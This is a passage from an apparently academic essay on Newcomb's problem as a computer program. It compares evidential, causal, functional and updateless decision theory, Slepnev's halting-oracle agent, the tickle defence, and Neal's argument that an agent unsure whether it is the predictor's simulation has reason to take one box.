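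If the errors are independent, an agent that intends to take one box knows that the hidden box is 99% likely to be full. Taking both boxes by mistake would not change this, because the mistake affects only one run. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $991,000. If the agent intends to take both boxes, the values are $10,000 and $11,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in each case, as it is under CDT.

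So the programmer has to decide whether to write one random variable or two, just as they had to decide between one function name and two. Slepnev makes the same point when he says giving the copies a shared source of randomness amounts to telling the agent where its copies are.

### Slepnev's halting-oracle remedy

Slepnev developed a better remedy with Nesov, which he presents in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. The agent can use it to find out whether a search for a particular proof would ever succeed, so it doesn't need a limit on proof length. The agent follows three steps:

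1. If the formal system proves that the agent does not take some act, take that act.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a payoff that the system proves would follow from it.
3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". It is meant to stop the system from proving that the agent won't take a particular action, since the agent would then immediately take that action and make the proof's conclusion false.

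In the program version, the system can prove from the world program that one-boxing implies a payoff of $1,000,000. Suppose it could also prove that one-boxing implies a payoff of $0. The payoff can't be both amounts, so the system could prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The first step would then make the agent one-box, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system proves only true statements, so it can't contain the misleading proof that one-boxing implies a payoff of $0.

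By the same reasoning, the system can't prove any other wrong payoff for either act. The agent finds that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so it takes one box. An agent of this kind would also take $10 over $5.

If the system is sound, the first step never makes the agent take an act. The agent is still a deterministic program, and anyone who assumes the system is sound can work out that it takes one box, but the system itself can't prove this. Slepnev writes that the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

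The remedy requires a halting oracle, which no real computer can have, and its second step fails when some act has no provable payoff. It also doesn't answer the two-boxer's objection, because the agent still compares what each act implies, not what it would cause. But it does show that one-boxing need not depend on an arbitrary limit on the agent's reasoning.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent can also run into trouble by knowing too much about the predictor. In Drescher's puzzle Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's whole calculation and see the result before it chooses. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason about how the agent will decide.

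Suppose the agent calculates the prediction and then treats it as settled. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the prediction was, so the agent takes both. The predictor can infer this without simulating anything, so it leaves the hidden box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't calculate the prediction, but could prove that it would be correct, would take one box and get $1,000,000.

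*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* reproduces both results using two formal systems, Peano arithmetic and ZFC. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. In both cases, the agent first looks for a proof that one of its acts pays $1,001,000, then for a proof that one pays $1,000,000, and then for a proof that one pays $1,000. It takes the first act for which it finds a proof.

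In the first case, the agent searches all proofs in ZFC up to a certain length, and the predictor searches Peano arithmetic without a limit. The agent can't trace the predictor's search to the end. But because ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, the agent can prove that the predictor will expect one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes. It proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and finds no proof that either act pays more, so it one-boxes. The predictor finds a proof of this and fills the hidden box.

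In the other case, the systems are swapped, so the agent has unlimited time but weaker axioms, and the predictor has stronger axioms but a limited search. The agent can trace that search and prove what the prediction will be. If the prediction is one-boxing, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If the prediction is two-boxing, the best payoff the agent can prove is $1,000, for taking both boxes, so it does that. ZFC has a short proof that the agent will take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the hidden box empty.

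The successful agent knows the prediction will be correct but doesn't know what it is. The unsuccessful agent knows what the prediction is but can't prove it will be correct. An agent that knew both would know its own decision before making it, and would face the problem of misleading proofs. A commenter on the post suggests that two-boxing may be right for an agent that can't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent. He still finds it worrying that the agent can prove one-boxing pays nothing but can't prove it pays $1,000,000.

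Causal decision theorists have a simpler defense of the unsuccessful agent. The agent knows what is in the box, and leaving the visible $1,000 behind would not improve the contents. Neal would not count this as Newcomb's problem, judging by his comments on a story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger. In the story, a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She says she is, takes both boxes, and finds the hidden one empty. Neal points out that she knew philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she could have worked out before choosing that the hidden box was empty, which made both boxes in effect transparent to her.

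In the program version, the agent can't learn the prediction in advance by running the predictor's code. That code is the agent's own, so the agent would have to run itself and would enter the endless loop. The Agent Simulates Predictor problem requires a predictor that uses a shorter method than running the agent.

### The tickle defence

Some philosophers have argued that self-knowledge would make EDT recommend two-boxing too. Ellery Eells developed this argument, known as the tickle defence, and Khan (2023) explains it in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. If an agent feels a tickle in its little finger exactly when the predictor has filled the hidden box, then once the agent knows whether it has the tickle, its choice gives it no further information about the box. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, since this pays $1,000 more.

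Agents don't usually have such a convenient tickle, but Eells thought that their beliefs and desires could do the same work. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. The gene can affect the decision to smoke only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that already knows it likes cigarettes therefore learns nothing more about its genes by deciding to smoke. If S is the state that matters, A is the act, and T describes the agent's beliefs and desires, the claim is that

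```
P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)
```

Neal's example shows how this could work in Newcomb's problem, although he uses it to make a point about random choice. Half of the participants take one box with a probability of 80%, and the other half with a probability of 20%. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly and predicts each person's more likely act, so it is right 80% of the time. A participant who knows they have settled on an 80% chance of one-boxing can infer that the hidden box is full. The act their random method then selects gives them no further evidence about the box, so EDT values two-boxing at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000.

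In the program version, the inner state that drives the choice is the stored code. If the agent has worked out what the code returns, the other act has probability zero and EDT can't evaluate it. This knowledge doesn't lead the agent to two-box, because it leaves no second option to compare.

If the agent has read its code but not worked out what it will output, both acts still seem possible. The agent also knows that the predictor's run of the code gives the same output as its own, so learning which act it takes would tell it whether the hidden box is full. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000.

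The tickle defence therefore fails in the program version. It needs an inner state that reveals the prediction without determining the act, as the 80% probability does for Neal's participants. Fixed code with no input has no such state, because whatever determines the prediction also determines the act. Independent random errors would provide one, which is why EDT recommended two-boxing when each run had its own 1% chance of error.

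Later versions of the defence rely on the process of deliberation. Khan describes a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which an agent gradually becomes more likely to choose whichever act currently looks better, and treats its own changing inclinations as evidence. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that an adequate account of deliberation lets the agent break the correlation between its act and the box's contents. Khan finds that Huttegger's method always leads EDT to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem but doesn't reliably reconcile EDT with CDT in the story about Death. In the program version, however, the predictor's run goes through the same deliberation and ends with the same answer, so noticing an inclination partway through gives the agent no reason to think the prediction is settled while its own choice is still open.

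Neal defines the problem so that it excludes the tickle defence. He requires that nothing a participant knows while deliberating, including that they feel inclined toward one box, changes the probability that the predictor is right about either act. The program version meets this condition as long as the agent considers both acts possible, because that probability is always 100%.

### Agents without access to their code

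*Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes robots that lack the self-knowledge Eells relied on. Half of them like smoking and gain 10 points from it, and the rest slightly dislike it. A hunter has a list of the robots that like smoking and destroys them whether they smoke or not, so they lose 100 points. The robots use their preferences to choose but can't observe those preferences directly, so their choices are their only evidence of what they like.

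If all the robots that like smoking smoked and no others did, smoking would be proof of being on the list. A robot following EDT would then value smoking at −90 and not smoking at 0, so it would avoid smoking, even though this can't remove it from the list. If almost none of the robots that like smoking smoked, smoking would no longer be evidence of being on the list, and they would want to smoke. The essay concludes that they end up smoking only slightly more often than they would by random error. Robots following CDT would smoke, because smoking is worth 10 points more whether or not they are on the list. The essay calls this a bad way to design an agent but suggests it may be a reasonable model of how people can be ignorant of their own values.

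People have some insight into their preferences, but they have no source code to read. Oesterheld remarks that he might have a vague model of how another person's brain works but can't run that person as he could run a program. A person facing Nozick's predictor can't prove that its method is equivalent to their own thinking. They have to rely on its track record, and may wonder whether they are typical of the people it has examined.

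People know what it is like to have a rule without knowing its result. Neal imagines someone who decides to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. They know the number and the rule, but they don't know what they will choose until they add up the digits.

People also seem to avoid the misleading proofs. *Embedded Agency* considers a person who is offered $5 or $10 and is sure they will take the $10. When asked what would happen if they took the $5, they may think of something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind. But they still see that they would have less money, and they take the $10. Researchers don't yet understand this ability well enough to program it.

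## Whether the agent could be the predictor's simulation

The causal argument for taking both boxes assumes that the agent chooses on line 7, when the hidden box is already full or empty. But the computer also runs the agent's code on line 2, and the output of that run determines what goes in the box. So an agent that can't tell which run it is in may have a reason to take only the hidden box, even under CDT.

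### The argument from simulation

Radford Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson arrived at this idea independently, and both applied it to people. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, finds the case for two boxes convincing except for one thing that he thinks philosophers have overlooked, which is how the predictor makes such accurate predictions. His answer leads to one-boxing:

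1. To predict difficult choices almost without error, the predictor has to measure a person's brain and simulate their thinking.
2. If functionalism is true, the simulation is conscious. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, whatever it is made of.
3. People facing the boxes therefore can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation.
4. If they are the simulation, their choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.
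5. Taking one box may therefore cause the real person to get $1,000,000, and at worst it costs the real person $1,000.

Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would advise taking both, whatever they see. Neal thinks this argument loses its force because the person choosing may be a simulation, in which case the friend may not be there. Neal also thinks that a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking one box.

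In his November 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Scott Aaronson defines anything that can predict your behavior as well as you can to be another copy of you. You could base your choice on whether some remembered names have an odd number of letters, so a predictor that reliably predicts the choice must be able to predict everything else about you. He calls predicting this choice "you-complete", after the problems in computer science whose solution would also solve every other problem in their class.

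Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others discussed prediction by replica without noticing that the person choosing might be the replica.

### How sure the agent has to be

Let *s* be the agent's probability that it is the simulation. If it is, taking one box instead of two adds $1,000,000 to what the real agent receives. If it is the real agent, taking one box loses $1,000. CDT's advantage for one-boxing is therefore

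```
s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000
```

At even odds this is $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. One-boxing is better whenever *s* × $1,001,000 is more than $1,000, or *s* is above 1/1001 (just under 0.001). CDT therefore recommends two-boxing only to an agent that is more than 99.9% sure it is not the simulation.

An agent may also doubt that the predictor uses simulation. Suppose the agent gives a probability of *r* to the predictor using simulation, and divides that probability equally between being the simulation and being the real agent. Then *s* is *r*/2, and one-boxing is better if *r* is above about 0.002.

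In his August 2026 paper, Neal sets out the four possible situations. All the payoffs go to the real person.

| | You are real, simulation takes one | You are real, simulation takes both | You are simulated, real person takes one | You are simulated, real person takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
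| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is better in the first two columns and one-boxing in the last two, so neither act dominates. The gain depends only on which of the two you are, so the CDT calculation doesn't need a probability for the other's choice. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online essay, presents the same argument but assumes that the other is equally likely to choose either option. On that assumption, one-boxing is worth $750,250 and two-boxing $250,750, so the difference is again $499,500.

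EDT also recommends one box here. Neal finds that EDT's advantage for one-boxing is $999,000 × *R*, where *R* is the predictor's accuracy. With a nearly perfect predictor, this is about twice CDT's figure of $499,500, because EDT also counts the benefit of the other's probable choice, while CDT counts only what either the agent or the simulation causes alone. If both take one box, their separate contributions of $499,500 add up to $999,000.

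One reader of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that a theory that reasons this way accepts backward causation and so is no longer CDT. But the simulation chooses first, then the predictor fills the box, and then the real person chooses, so no cause comes after its effect. Another participant suggested treating the simulation and the real person as different people making two decisions. He compared uncertainty about which one you are to knowing that you are descended from someone famous without knowing whether you are their grandchild or great-grandchild, which causes no trouble for CDT.

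The reasoning also differs from FDT's. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that under the simulation argument, an agent influences either the prediction or the physical choice, but never both. An agent that follows FDT treats its decision as fixing both.

### Several imperfect simulations

If the predictor simulates the agent once, the agent gains nothing by choosing at random. Aaronson considers a person who takes one box with probability *p* and a predictor that fills the box with the same probability. The expected payoff is $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1.

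Neal shows that this changes if the predictor runs three simulations and goes with the majority. A predictor might do this if its measurements were imperfect and it used random variation to stand for what it didn't know. Suppose the real person and all three simulations independently take one box with probability *p*. The probability that at least two of the simulations do so is

```
q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³
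```

The real person's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*). It is highest where *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/6000, at a *p* of about 0.99983. The person then expects $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always taking one box. At this *p*, the person occasionally wins the extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, but it is much rarer for two of the three simulations to do so together.

A participant can reach the same answer without taking an outsider's view. They have a 1/4 chance of being the real person and a 3/4 chance of being a simulation. A simulation's choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has a probability of 2*p*(1 − *p*). The gain from taking one box is therefore

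```
−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000
```

This is zero at Neal's value of *p* and negative at any higher value, so a participant more likely than that to take one box would have a reason to lower the probability.

If *p* is exactly 0 or 1, the other two simulations never disagree, so the formula gives −$250 and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Someone who expects every copy of themselves to take both boxes has no causal reason to do otherwise, even though they will leave with $1,000. CDT can therefore recommend a good policy here when the agent is unsure whether it is a simulation, but it can also recommend a very bad one.

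### When CDT agrees with the best policy in advance

To see how far this approach extends, Cooper and colleagues look for beliefs about being a simulation under which CDT would recommend the policy with the highest expected payoff, as calculated before the agent meets the problem.

One of their examples is a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. In advance, a policy of one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000, and a policy of two-boxing has an expected value of $251,000.

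The probability that an agent facing the boxes is the simulation depends on how one answers the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, remembers no earlier waking, and has to say how likely heads is. "Halfers" keep the probability of heads at 1/2. In the box problem, they split the remaining 1/2 equally between being real and being simulated after tails, so the agent's probability of being the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" weight each kind of run by the number expected, so they assign 1/3 each to being real after heads, real after tails and simulated after tails.

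CDT favors one-boxing by $249,250 on the halfer's probabilities and by about $332,667 on the thirder's. The set-up contains 1.5 runs of the agent on average, and multiplying the thirder's figure by 1.5 gives $499,000, the advantage of one-boxing in advance. The figures match because thirding weights each run by how often it is expected to occur, so adding up the effects of the runs gives the effect on the average payoff.

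Cooper and colleagues say that CDT is compatible with a policy if an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to do anything else. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had proved in 1997 that if the only dependence is through exact copies that randomize independently, CDT with thirding is compatible with every policy that is best in advance. Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors that respond to the agent in more complicated ways:

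- If the prediction depends on a fixed number of sampled choices, the agent can treat each sample as a simulation and apply thirding directly.
- If the prediction's probabilities change continuously with the agent's policy, a series of simulation models can approximate the predictor. Some policies that CDT allows in those models get closer and closer to the best in advance.
- If the probabilities also have a well-defined rate of change at every policy, the agent needs no explicit simulations. It can weight each part of the world that depends on it, using how quickly that part responds to small changes in its policy. CDT is then compatible with the best policy in advance.

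CDT can still be compatible with policies other than the best one under these results. In one of the paper's examples, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, Dorothea thinks there is a 6/7 chance that she is a simulation run by her twin. CDT is then compatible with never cooperating, with cooperating about 36% of the time, and with cooperating about 88% of the time. Cooperating 88% of the time is the best possible policy, with an average payoff of about 2.19. Cooperating 36% of the time is the worst possible, with an average of about 1.68.

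The approach fails if the prediction changes abruptly. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to the agent, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy to adopt in advance is never to drink. But under CDT, an agent that expects to follow this policy has a reason to drink. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe and it would do better to drink. If it is in the predictor's model, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink either way.

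This result holds under any reasonable beliefs about being a simulation. To count beliefs as reasonable, Cooper and colleagues require only that the agent give some probability to being each exact copy of itself that exists, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

The results also require each run to randomize independently. According to the paper, a CDT agent that can't randomize may have no compatible policy, or only policies that lead to guaranteed losses. The agent in the listing can't randomize. This doesn't matter with the single call on line 2, since one-boxing still has the $499,500 advantage, but it does matter for programs that call the agent several times.

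A causal decision theorist also doesn't have to accept the standard. Cooper and colleagues judge policies in advance as EDT would, but CDT can recommend two-boxing even in advance, for example if the predictor examined the person's genes at birth. So agreement with the best policy gives a two-boxer no reason to adopt these beliefs. They must be plausible on other grounds, and they are when the predictor runs a simulation, because the agent may be in it.

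### Is the simulation a subject?

Neal assumes functionalism in both papers. Someone who rejects it may think that the simulation is a "zombie", which behaves like a person but has no experiences. If so, Neal says, you know that you are conscious and can conclude that you are not the simulation. He would then take both boxes, as he would if the prediction were based on sorting people into categories.

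The program version depends less on this premise. A very simple `agent()` is presumably not conscious on either line, so consciousness can't distinguish the two runs. If its code contained the step "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation", the computer would also execute that step on line 2, where the conclusion would be false. A programmer can still ask what probability the code should assign to being on line 2. One half is the natural answer, because the code runs once on each line.

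A causal decision theorist may object that such a program has no self, so the question of where it is doesn't arise. But the CDT calculation only requires the program to assign a probability to each causal position it might occupy. If it can assign probabilities to what a box contains, there seems to be no reason it can't assign them to its own position too.

### Does the simulation care about the real agent?

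The simulated agent will never spend the money. One reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated person would find when they opened the box. Another replied that the predictor could end the simulation at that point, since it would already have what it needed.

If simulated people cared nothing about their real counterparts, they would have no stake in the choice. Neal accepts that someone with this attitude should decide as if they were real, so CDT would recommend taking two boxes and EDT one. He thinks the attitude would be bizarre, because you can never be sure that you aren't the real person. He also doubts that it is coherent, because who you are changes from minute to minute, and a concern limited to the present "me" would exclude your future self. In 2006 he suggested another way to avoid the difficulty: suppose that you had always intended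 to give the money to charity.

Aaronson assumes, as part of the problem, that the simulation wants the real person to earn as much as possible. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that the argument may fail at this assumption, but adds that a designer would want to build an agent with this goal.

CDT can recommend one-boxing even if you would care very little about the real person if you were the simulation. Suppose that, as the simulation, you value a dollar for the real person at *c* dollars. At even odds of being the simulation, one-boxing is better if *c* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means valuing that dollar at more than one-tenth of a cent.

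The programmer decides this when writing the program's goal. Slepnev's agent tries to maximize the value that `world()` returns, which is the same whichever line the computer has reached. A programmer could instead make each run value only the money it collects itself. The run on line 2 collects nothing, so this agent would decide as if it were on line 7, take both boxes in both runs, and leave with $1,000.

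### Can a prediction be exact without a simulation?

Neal argues that predicting a person's choice with about 99.99% accuracy requires a detailed simulation of the person and their surroundings, because the choice may depend on whether a memory happens to surface or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. In 2006 he put the burden of proof on anyone who thought such accuracy was possible without either simulation or backward causation.

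Several readers of Aaronson's post thought the predictor could predict a person's choice without fully simulating them. One pointed out that it only has to predict which boxes the person takes, and that this might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that people can base the choice on any memory or feeling they like. Another reader doubted this, because people can do only a limited amount of calculation. The first reader later added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether someone knew and accepted it. It could then easily predict that most people would take one box, and taking both would be the better choice.

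Aaronson also replied that he was defining a complete emulation as anything that can predict a person's behavior. An accurate predictor then contains a copy of the person by definition, but it doesn't follow that the copy thinks or has any reason to wonder where it is.

A predictor can predict a program exactly without simulating it, by searching for proofs instead. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify even with a prediction made this way, since whether it identifies with something might depend only on how that thing behaves. This would extend the argument to any perfect predictor. But it is much harder to believe that you might be a line in a proof than that you might be a running copy of your own code, and a two-boxer can accept the second possibility without the first.

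The program version avoids the difficulty because line 2 does run the agent. It also avoids a physical obstacle to simulating a person. Neal points out that quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to copy an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original, so a perfect simulation of a person is impossible. But an AI on an ordinary digital computer can be copied exactly, and in an artificial environment the copy would give a perfect prediction.

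### Two identical runs: one agent or two?

Neal asks whether an AI and its exact duplicate, running on two computers in identical environments, would be one conscious being or two. If they would be two, he asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors would also produce two. If they would be one, he asks whether a barely visible difference in color between the environments would make them two. He ends by asking whether the answer matters for anything.

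In the program version, CDT recommends one-boxing whether the two runs are separate agents or a single agent, but the size of the advantage differs. If each run is a separate agent, the advantage of one-boxing is $499,500. If a single agent is present in both runs, its decision causes both outputs, and the advantage is the full $999,000.

The number of runs can matter more. Suppose a programmer changes line 2 so that it calls the agent three times and uses the majority answer:

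```
 2       prediction = majority(agent(), agent(), agent())
```

For any deterministic agent, this program returns the same payoff as the original. Neal sets such cases aside because repeating a deterministic simulation doesn't improve a prediction. But suppose the agent treats each run as separate. The other two simulations always agree, so changing one answer never changes the majority. By Neal's formula, CDT then gives one-boxing an expected loss of $250 and recommends taking both boxes.

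FDT and UDT recommend one box for both programs. CDT recommends one box for the program whose line 2 contains a single call, but for the other program only if all four runs count as one agent. Neal thinks his result about randomizing refutes the idea that the real person and the simulations are a single person who necessarily chooses the same way in every run. The result does refute this for runs that can randomize separately, because their choices can differ, but it can't settle the matter for deterministic calls with no input, whose outputs always match.

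### Telling the runs apart

Since `agent()` takes no input, the computer performs exactly the same steps on lines 2 and 7, and the agent has the same evidence in both runs. Nozick's person knows that the predictor has already acted, but no version of `agent()` can include this information and be right in both runs. If a programmer writes "the box is already full or empty" into its code, that statement is false during the run on line 2.

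This affects the usual causal argument for two-boxing, which sets X2 and holds X1 fixed. That method correctly shows what the second run causes. But CDT is supposed to guide an agent by its own probabilities, and the agent doesn't know that it is in the second run.

A programmer could try to tell it by adding an input:

```
 2       prediction = agent("simulation")
 7       choice = agent("real")
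```

The agent can now return different answers on the two lines:

```
def agent(run):
    if run == "simulation":
        return "one box"
    else:
        return "two boxes"
```

Line 2 now produces "one box", so the program puts $1,000,000 in the hidden box. Line 7 produces "two boxes", so the prediction is wrong and the agent collects $1,001,000. CDT recommends this behavior to an agent that wants the real run to earn as much as possible, because each run makes the choice that causes the highest payoff. FDT recommends it too, because the function can return different outputs for "simulation" and "real".

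The predictor can prevent this by passing "real" on both lines. The inputs are then identical, so the outputs match again. But an agent that has read the world program knows that it would receive "real" in either run, so it can't use the label to work out which run it is in. If it trusts the label anyway and follows CDT, it takes both boxes in both runs and gets $1,000.

If the agent can't tell the runs apart, CDT may recommend taking one box, as long as the agent thinks it likely enough that it is the simulation and cares about the real payoff. A program with a single call on line 2 then doesn't distinguish CDT from EDT, FDT or UDT, and an agent's success at one-boxing isn't evidence against CDT. Neal draws the same conclusion about CDT and EDT for human participants. He acknowledges that people who don't know whether they are real may not be in a proper Newcomb problem, because they can't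 be confident that the predictor has already filled the box. If so, he thinks a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

If the agent can tell the runs apart, running its code no longer guarantees a correct prediction. The predictor might still be correct because the agents happen to ignore the label and give the same answer in both runs. It might also work out what `agent("real")` returns without running it, for example by finding a proof. In that case, an agent that receives "real" can trust the label and knows that the box is already full or empty. CDT then recommends taking both boxes and FDT recommends taking one, as in the original problem.

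Cooper and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colors. If each twin considers only situations that match what they see, neither thinks they might be the other, and CDT may not be compatible with the policy that is best in advance. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow agents to assign some probability to being in a situation that doesn't match their observations. This yields the desired policy, but a twin who sees that they are wearing red shoes has no ordinary reason to think they might be the one wearing blue.

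## Whether the program version is still Nozick's problem

A two-boxer can concede that taking one box is right in the program version but reply that Nozick posed a different problem. Whether that reply is fair depends on what makes two decision problems the same.

### What makes two decision problems the same

Two problems could count as the same if they offer the same acts and payoffs, and each act goes with each outcome equally often in both. Cooper and colleagues define a decision problem in roughly this way. Their definition includes the possible acts, the payoffs, the rules for how one state of the world leads to the next, and a "dependence function", which gives the probability of each prediction for any policy the agent might follow. It leaves out the predictor's method and the agent's observations. They acknowledge that it may therefore not determine what ordinary CDT recommends.

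On this test, the program version differs from the original only in having a perfect predictor instead of a nearly perfect one. But a predictor that read people's choices from a gene would also pass, and so would Nozick's inherited disease case with matching payoffs and probabilities. The test suits EDT, for which only the payoffs and probabilities matter, but a causal decision theorist has no reason to accept it.

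A stricter test requires the two versions to have the same causal structure. Nozick's extraterrestrial student measures the state of people's brains, so an earlier state of the person causes both the prediction and the choice. In the program version, the stored code causes both, so it passes the test. However, a prediction based on a gene would also pass if the gene caused both the prediction and the choice. FDT treats the gene and the simulation differently, because only the simulation computes the agent's decision function.

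To count as the same problem, two problems might also have to give the agent the same knowledge, and Nozick's problem and the program version do not. Nozick's person knows that the predictor has already acted but not how it predicts, whereas an agent that has read the listing knows exactly how the predictor works but can't tell whether the agent itself is on line 2 or line 7.

None of these tests is neutral, because decision theorists disagree about which differences can change the right choice. It is safer to count two problems as the same only if they match in every respect that any competing theory treats as relevant. By that standard, Nozick's description covers many different problems. Nozick (1969) writes that "one might tell a longer story" about why the person trusts the predictor, but doesn't say how the predictor works. *Against Newcomb* (2025) quotes a 2018 wording by Arif Ahmed,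 which some writers call "Standard Newcomb", and it also mentions only the predictor's "excellent track record". The program version is therefore at most one of the problems that fit Nozick's description.

### Published conditions on a genuine Newcomb problem

Some philosophers have listed the conditions a case must meet to count as a Newcomb problem. Neal gives thirteen, which he considers mostly uncontroversial. The table compares them with the program version.

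| Neal's condition | Program version |
|---|---|
| Participants are human beings | Breaks it |
| The pool of participants includes one-boxers, two-boxers and careful thinkers | Leaves it open |
| The predictor is part of the physical world and can't see the future | Meets it |
| Examining participants doesn't alter their thinking | Meets it |
| The predictor fills the boxes after the examination, and the contents can't change later | Meets it |
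| Participants then have ample time to deliberate | Meets it on line 7 only |
| Participants are free to reconsider and reach a new conclusion | Disputable |
| Participants then choose and keep the money | Meets it |
| The predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers | Meets it |
| Participants are sure of the set-up | Leaves it open |
| Nothing a participant knows changes the probability that the prediction is right, given the act | Meets it if both acts seem possible |
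| Participants value only money, in proportion to the amount | Leaves it open |
| Participants care only about their own payoff in this one episode | Leaves it open |

The program version clearly breaks the first condition. Neal calls the problem for AI participants interesting but says it is not the standard one, and that the right decision for an AI may not be the right decision for a human. On its own, this is a weak objection. The argument that the box is already full or empty has no premise about being human, so a two-boxer who relies on it has to explain why it would fail for a program. The better explanations rely on other differences, such as the fact that nobody can copy a person exactly.

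Whether the condition about the pool of participants is met depends on what goes into `agent()`. Neal points out that perfectly rational participants would all make the same choice, which would make the predictor's task trivial. People who use the listing to work out what an ideal agent would do are imagining such a pool. But the listing works with any deterministic agent, so a programmer could also run a mixture of one-boxers and two-boxers through it.

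Neal requires that the agent have ample time to think after the boxes are filled or left empty. Deliberation before then could influence the prediction, and EDT and CDT might then agree. He dismisses a proposal to predict choices from brain signals that appear 350 to 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, because it leaves less than half a second between the prediction and the choice. The agent in the program has as much time to think as its code takes to run, but it completes all its deliberation on line 2 before repeating it on line 7.

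This also makes it hard to say whether the agent is free to reconsider. Wolfgang Spohn holds that people have in effect decided before the prediction, even if they have never thought about the question, because thinking about it only reveals a view they already held. Neal replies that people can reconsider a view and come to a quite different one, and he doesn't require indeterminism for this. During the run on line 7, the agent can weigh arguments and revise a provisional answer, but it must end with the answer that the run on line 2 gave. If the earlier run counts as the agent's own thinking, the agent can't reach a new conclusion, but it can if that run counts as somebody else's.

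The requirement that participants care only about their own payoff causes a similar difficulty. In the argument from simulation, an agent on line 2 takes one box for the sake of the agent on line 7. This violates the requirement if the two agents are separate participants, but not if they are the same participant.

The listing's predictor is always right, so it is equally accurate about both kinds of agent. Neal doesn't consider perfect predictors, since he can't see how one could exist or how a participant could be certain of having met one. Nozick thought people would disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if its accuracy were 60%. Neal suspects many people would still take only one box. He also reports that, according to Wolpert and Benford, Newcomb didn't insist on a perfect predictor.

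The causal decision theorist James Joyce published a shorter list, of five conditions, in 2018. Gallow gives the first two in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the collection in which the list appeared. The first is that each possible act has a matching earlier brain state, and the agent is certain of performing the act if and only if they were in that state. The second is that the agent believes the prediction correlates with the brain state. According to Neal, the other three correspond to his own conditions about when the predictor fills the boxes, how accurate it is, and the freedom to reconsider.

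The program version meets Joyce's first two conditions exactly when stored code replaces the brain state. Joyce's definition, which he uses in defending CDT, already makes the agent certain that an earlier state and the act go together. This would weaken any complaint from two-boxers that the code's determinism changes the problem. Neal objects that mentioning brain states restricts the predictor's method unnecessarily, and that knowing a brain state wouldn't be enough for very reliable prediction.

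Gallow finds that contributors to the collection use the name "Newcomb's problem" inconsistently. José Luis Bermúdez applies it only to cases where EDT and CDT recommend different choices. By his definition, the program version isn't a Newcomb problem for an agent that may be the simulation, since both theories recommend taking one box. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that one-boxing should count as causing the earlier prediction. EDT and CDT then both recommend one-boxing, so what Price and Liu call Newcomb's problem isn't one by Bermúdez's or Joyce's definition. Gallow attributes the confusion partly to the different questions that these authors want the problem to answer. For example, someone studying whether causes can come after their effects shouldn't define the problem in a way that rules this out.

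### Whether Nozick's description was ever complete

If the original problem was incomplete, a program that fills in the missing details doesn't change them. As described earlier, Isaac Levi complained that participants can't infer from high overall accuracy how accurate the predictor is about people who choose as they do. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to the problem shows how natural this reading is. As Neal quotes him, Stalnaker thought taking both boxes was so obviously right that a predictor could be about 90% accurate by predicting that everyone would do it. He later learned that many people take one. The program avoids Levi's objection because it correctly predicts both kinds of agent.

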